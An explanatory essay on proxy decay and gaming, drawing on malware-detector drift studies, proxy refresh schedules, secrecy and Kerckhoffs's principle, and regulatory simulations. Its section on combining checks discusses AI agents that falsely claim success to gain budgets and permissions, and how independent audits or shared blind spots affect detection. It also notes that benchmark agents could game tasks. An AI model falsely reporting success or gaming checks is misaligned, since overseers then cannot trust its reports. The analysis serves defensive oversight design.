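Malware researchers can measure a detector's decay unusually well, because they can train it on old apps and test it on later ones. They often report the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of malware the detector catches.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested malware detectors on about 130,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malware. When the apps were split at random into training and test sets, the detectors DREBIN and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. A random split lets a detector learn from future apps and often puts close variants of the same malware in both sets.

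Testing on later data also changed which detector looked best. MaMaDroid had the highest published score, up to 0.99, but it came last on the later apps. A deep-learning detector came first on those apps, with an average of 0.64. DREBIN did better than the deep-learning detector for the first few months, so the best choice depends on how soon the user can retrain.

MaMaDroid's published score also came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware. A detector that catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps has an F1 score of 0.71 if 10% of the apps are malware, but 0.89 if 90% are. A reference sample therefore has to resemble the cases the proxy will be used on.

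Two newer datasets cover a much longer period. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) contains over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, and *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) contains about 859,000. The table shows how a common type of detector performed in each study after training on apps from 2013 and 2014 (LAMDA) or 2013 alone (McNdroid).

| Test apps | F1, LAMDA | Malware missed, LAMDA | False alarms, LAMDA | F1, McNdroid |
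|---|---|---|---|---|
| From about the same time | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.40 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.36 |

As the detector began to miss most malware, it also raised fewer false alarms. A company that judged it by complaints from the makers of blocked apps would have thought the detector was improving.

Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps changed more than malware did, especially in the structure of their code, probably because Android itself changed. Some of the decline would therefore have happened even if no attacker had reacted to the detector.

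### What it costs to keep a detector up to date

Retraining requires new labels, which are slow to arrive. These studies count an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flag it, but Pendlebury and colleagues cite research showing that antivirus results take about a year to stabilise. People can label apps sooner, at an estimated 80 a day for an average company. The table shows how DREBIN's performance over two years changed when people labelled the apps it classified with the least certainty.

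| Apps labelled | Days of work | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 709 | 9 | 0.71 |
| 3,589 | 45 | 0.78 |
| 17,989 | 225 | 0.82 |
| 71,988 (all) | 900 | 0.82 |

More than half of the possible gain came from labelling 1% of the apps. But the detector will not select a malicious app for labelling if it classifies the app as harmless with high confidence, so attackers can avoid scrutiny by causing such mistakes. Some labels should therefore go to randomly chosen apps, which also gives an unbiased estimate of how much malware the detector misses.

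Regular retraining slows the decline but may not stop it. With 400 new labels a month, the best method that Kamol and colleagues tried scored 0.96 on apps from 2014, 0.87 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 0.71 on later ones.

Designers can save work by retraining only when incoming data change. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared this with retraining after every batch of 50 apps and found that it was nearly as accurate with fewer retrainings. The result is an upper limit because the researchers tuned the models on the test data. The task was also to tell two malware families apart, not malware from harmless apps.

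Their alarms need no labels because they check only whether the apps have changed. This makes them inexpensive, but they cannot detect a change in what the same features mean. Similarly, if students start memorising answers, their exam papers may look much like those of students who understand the subject. One of the alarms also compares each batch only with the one before, so it could miss a gradual change.

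### When to refresh the proxy

The time between checks should depend on how quickly uncertainty grows. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) estimates this for a firm that uses an AI agent and evaluates it in batches. If the agent's failure rate drifts at random, the standard deviation of the firm's estimate h weeks after the last evaluation is

√(P + qh)

where P is the variance just after the evaluation and q is the variance that each week adds. For critical failures, the standard deviation was 1.9 percentage points after four weeks, 2.4 after eight and 2.9 after twelve. These figures fit a P of about 1.2 and a q of about 0.6. A firm that wanted to keep the standard deviation below 2 points would therefore have to evaluate the agent at least every four or five weeks.

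The failure rate's best and worst levels were only about four points apart, so after three months without an evaluation the firm could not tell which level the rate was near. The estimate of q is imprecise because the firm had run only 14 batches. It also excludes changes the firm makes to the agent itself, but the firm can run an evaluation after each of those.

How often to change the proxy depends on how quickly people learn to game it. Suppose they need T days to learn, after which gaming costs the designer d per day. Each refresh costs c and makes everyone start again. If the designer refreshes every L days, and L is at least T, the average cost per day is

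(c + d(L − T))/L = d + (c − dT)/L

If c is less than dT, the cost is lowest when L equals T, so the designer should refresh just as people finish learning. If c is greater than dT, refreshing costs more than it saves.

For example, suppose people take 30 days to learn to game a proxy, gaming then costs $1,000 a day, and a refresh costs $12,000. Refreshing every 30 days costs $400 a day on average, refreshing every 60 days costs $700, and never refreshing costs $1,000 in the long run. But if the new version is similar enough to the old one that people learn it in 10 days, a refresh prevents only $10,000 in losses (dT), which is less than it costs. A designer can therefore gain more from making versions less alike than from changing them more often.

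In practice, people learn at different speeds and the designer has to estimate T. One way is to keep some old items in each new version and compare scores on the old and new items, after adjusting for difficulty as exam boards do. If people begin to do better on the old items, those items have probably leaked. The designer also has to consider whether people will anticipate frequent updates, as the ride-hailing drivers did.

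A refresh can also depend on results instead of dates. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes a benchmark of computer-checked proofs that changes only when the best agent solves more than 30% of the tasks. The benchmark then retires tasks that every agent has solved, and it limits how many it retires to prevent sudden jumps in difficulty. But on a test where cheating is possible, an agent could game a quarter of the tasks without triggering an update.

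### How much feedback to give

Detailed feedback helps people learn a proxy faster. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners and revise them until no scanner detects them. A scanner that returned results a day later, or accepted only a few files from each user, would slow the developers down.

In the earlier leaderboard example, a limit of ten submissions instead of 400 would cut the voting attack's expected score from about 56% to 51%, if it applied per person rather than per account.

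Honest participants need feedback to find and correct real mistakes. A designer can give them full details about items that will not appear again. For instance, a school can return every marked exam paper with the correct answers, as long as it retires those questions. This is harder when there are few items or when new ones take a lot of work to write.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

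In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy has the whole system. Only the key should have to be secret, because users can replace a key much more easily than a system. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply lessons from computer security to the debate about openness in AI. They accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but argue that it is a mistake to rely mainly on secrecy, because doing so gives a false sense of security and keeps outsiders from finding faults.

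A changing proxy can follow the same principle by publishing the rule and the odds while keeping each draw secret.

| Proxy | Public | Secret until use |
|---|---|---|
| School exam | The 200 topics, and that ten will come up at random | The ten topics |
| Police checkpoints | The campaign, the possible roads and the odds for each | Tonight's road |
| AI benchmark | The types of task, the scoring method and the refresh schedule | The current test items |

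A designer can test a plan by asking what would happen if each secret leaked. If the ten exam topics leaked, the school could draw another ten the same day. But if it had secretly tested the same ten topics every year, a leak would force it to design a new exam. In the Kenyan phone experiment, publishing the formula harmed the standard rule more than the rule that accounted for gaming.

Test items can be faulty or unfair, unlike cipher keys, which can be any random number. Publishing the items after use lets outsiders find mistakes, though too late for the people who have already taken the test. Hall and colleagues describe a similar compromise for security flaws, in which researchers tell the developer privately and publish the details after the developer has had time to fix the flaw. People who find a way to game a proxy could report it the same way.

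If the draw is secret, people also have to trust that the designer did not choose the result. To prove that it didn't, the school can pick a secret number and publish a cryptographic fingerprint that doesn't reveal it. The school then combines the number with the result of a later public lottery to select the ten topics. After the exam, it reveals the number, and anyone can check it against the fingerprint and repeat the draw.

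### Combining independent checks

A designer can also use several checks at once, so that gaming one of them is not enough. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, analyses this for AI agents whose budgets and permissions depend on their results, and which might falsely claim success. If each of K independent checks catches a false claim with probability s, the share that escapes is

(1 − s)^K

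If four checks each independently catch half of the false claims, about 6% go undetected. But if all four always miss the same claims, half go undetected, the same as with a single check.

Most real checks are somewhere in between. Suppose the four checks each catch half of all false claims, but none can detect a particular fifth of them. Each check must then catch 62.5% of the rest. About 22% of false claims escape all four, and adding more checks with the same blind spot could not reduce this below 20%. A designer can look for such blind spots by planting known false claims and counting how many get past every check.

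Su presents the formula as a limit on the gaming rate, which the paper defines as the share of claimed successes that are false. It actually limits the share of false claims that escape the checks, and the two shares can be very different. If an agent makes 80 false claims and 20 true ones, about five false claims escape the four independent checks, so a fifth of the 25 accepted claims are false.

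Using more checks also means wrongly flagging more honest claims. The table is based on four hypothetical, independent checks that each catch half of the false claims and wrongly flag 5% of the honest ones.

| A claim fails if | False claims that escape | Honest claims that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One particular check flags it | 50% | 5% |
| Any of the four flags it | 6% | 19% |
| At least two of the four flag it | 31% | 1.4% |

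Requiring two flags before a penalty protects honest participants but lets far more gaming through. Alternatively, a single flag could trigger a closer review by a person, and only that review could lead to a penalty.

Su's evidence for combining checks is weak. In the simulations, reviewing agents on success alone instead of several measures raised the gaming rate only from 11.5% to 11.7%. Removing verification altogether raised it to 13.7%. An experiment with two real language models could not test the formula, because the models made almost no false claims. Su also warns that the checks are no longer independent if an agent can influence which one it faces. The proposed design therefore assigns audits at random and keeps some tasks out of every decision about the agent, to serve as a reference measure.

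Kamol and colleagues trained three detectors on real apps, one using the contents of each app's files, another its behaviour when it runs and the third the structure of its code. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement among the three fell from 0.77 for apps from 2014 to below zero for those from 2024. A designer can use growing disagreement like this as a warning that something has changed, without needing any new labels.

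Using all three kinds of information raised the F1 score from 0.36 to 0.48 on apps from 2018 to 2025, but did not help on apps from 2016 and 2017. The 0.48 came from the best of several ways of combining the information, and results varied widely from year to year. Checks that use different evidence can therefore still all get worse at the same time.

### Do changing rules work when firms learn?

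A simulation in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) suggests that checking outcomes matters more than changing the rules. In each run, 80 firms choose among seven strategies that range from exceeding a legal standard to openly breaking it. They learn which strategies are profitable and copy successful competitors. The table compares results under five kinds of regulation, averaged over 30 runs.

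| Rules | Harm to consumers | Firms just inside the limit | Loophole-shifting | Amount of rule change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 0.175 | 37% | 14.5% | 0 |
| Clear and fixed | 0.202 | 41% | 11.4% | 0 |
| Clear, with ordinary updates | 0.194 | 41% | 12.2% | 0.24 |
| Clear, set by a learning regulator | 0.183 | 38% | 13.3% | 3.11 |
| Clear, with anti-gaming measures | 0.177 | 38% | 12.6% | 0.20 |

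Ordinary updates tighten the limit or increase audits when harm rises or firms cluster near the limit. They reduced harm by about 4% compared with clear fixed rules, but the share of firms just inside the limit hardly changed. Some firms responded to the updates by exploiting loopholes to meet the formal rule while keeping a profitable risk, and the share using this strategy rose slightly.

The anti-gaming version reduced harm by about 12% without increasing the expected number of audits. It adds some randomness to the audits and lets the regulator intervene when a delayed, imprecise measure of actual harm is too high. In a smaller set of runs, removing this outcome check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomness raised it only to 0.179. The outcome check works like a reference measure, so it is useful only if the regulator can observe harm reasonably well.

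Vague rules did about as well on harm as the anti-gaming version, partly because the model assumes that clear rules help firms copy one another and make loopholes more harmful. The result is therefore limited evidence for secrecy over Kerckhoffs's principle. The simulation also leaves out courts and legal advice, and He did not fit it to any real industry, so its percentages are not forecasts. It does show that ordinary updates can fail to stop gaming.

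### Making a published score harder to game

A regulator that cannot observe harm directly may be able to repair the score it uses. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, consider a regulator that judges a website by the harm scores an automatic classifier gives its recommended posts. Suppose the classifier scores a hateful post 0.9 out of 1 but scores a reworded version with the same meaning only 0.1. If the regulator allows an average score of up to 0.2, the site could pass by recommending only the reworded version.

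Their solution is to publish groups of posts that mean the same thing and give every post the highest score in its group. Both versions then score 0.9, so rewording gains nothing. The regulator can also calculate a limit on the share of recommendations that are harmful:

H ≤ M/α + η

H is the share of recommendations that are harmful, M is the site's average score, α is the lowest score of any harmful group, and η allows for mistakes in the grouping and labels. In one of the paper's examples, with M at 0.20, α at 0.85 and no mistakes, at most 23.5% of recommendations can be harmful. Without the repair, the lowest score of a harmful post is 0.10 and the formula gives 200%, so it doesn't limit the harmful share.

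The guarantee holds for any mix of listed posts the site chooses, and it requires no secrecy. But the allowance for mistakes, η, has to cover the worst case. If people have mislabelled 2% of posts, setting η to 2% would be too low, because the site could recommend only those posts. The guarantee also does not cover new kinds of rewording outside the published groups. Burnat and Davidson tested the method on artificial examples and do not claim it is ready for real audits.

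### Who may change the measure?

Someone has to decide when the proxy changes, and people who cannot game a score may try to influence that decision instead. Burnat and Davidson leave this kind of influence out of their analysis. *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (2026) proposes a formula that limits the size of each update and combines technical evidence with the preferences of the people affected. The formula shows how much weight each group gets, but people still have to choose the weights. A sensible precaution is to keep the decision away from anyone whose results depend on it, including staff whose performance the proxy measures.

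How much notice people are owed depends on what is changing. A school that adds a topic to the syllabus should announce it before the course begins, but it does not need to announce which topics it draws for each exam. Similarly, regulators may choose at random whom to inspect but should not create hidden legal requirements. Notice also gives people who want to game the exam time to prepare, but this does little harm if the only useful preparation is to learn the new topic.

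Sometimes a designer has to close a loophole before giving notice. The change should then apply only to later results, because people who followed the old rule could not have known about the new one. One recommendation is that a regulator respond to signs of gaming with a review or closer audit, and use automatic penalties only where the law explicitly allows them. The firm should receive notice and reasons, and be able to challenge the decision, so the regulator has to record why it acted.

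Each change also burdens honest participants, who have to learn the new rule and may lose the benefit of earlier preparation. Large organisations can usually handle this more easily than small ones. In He's simulation, the learning regulator changed the rules about 15 times as much as the anti-gaming version did and still allowed slightly more harm.

A trial period can show who would lose from a change before it takes effect. The designer scores everyone on both the old and new versions but bases decisions only on the old one. If honest participants in one subgroup do much worse on the new version, the designer can correct it or give them more time. Because the trial also lets gamers practise, it should use items that will not appear in the final version.
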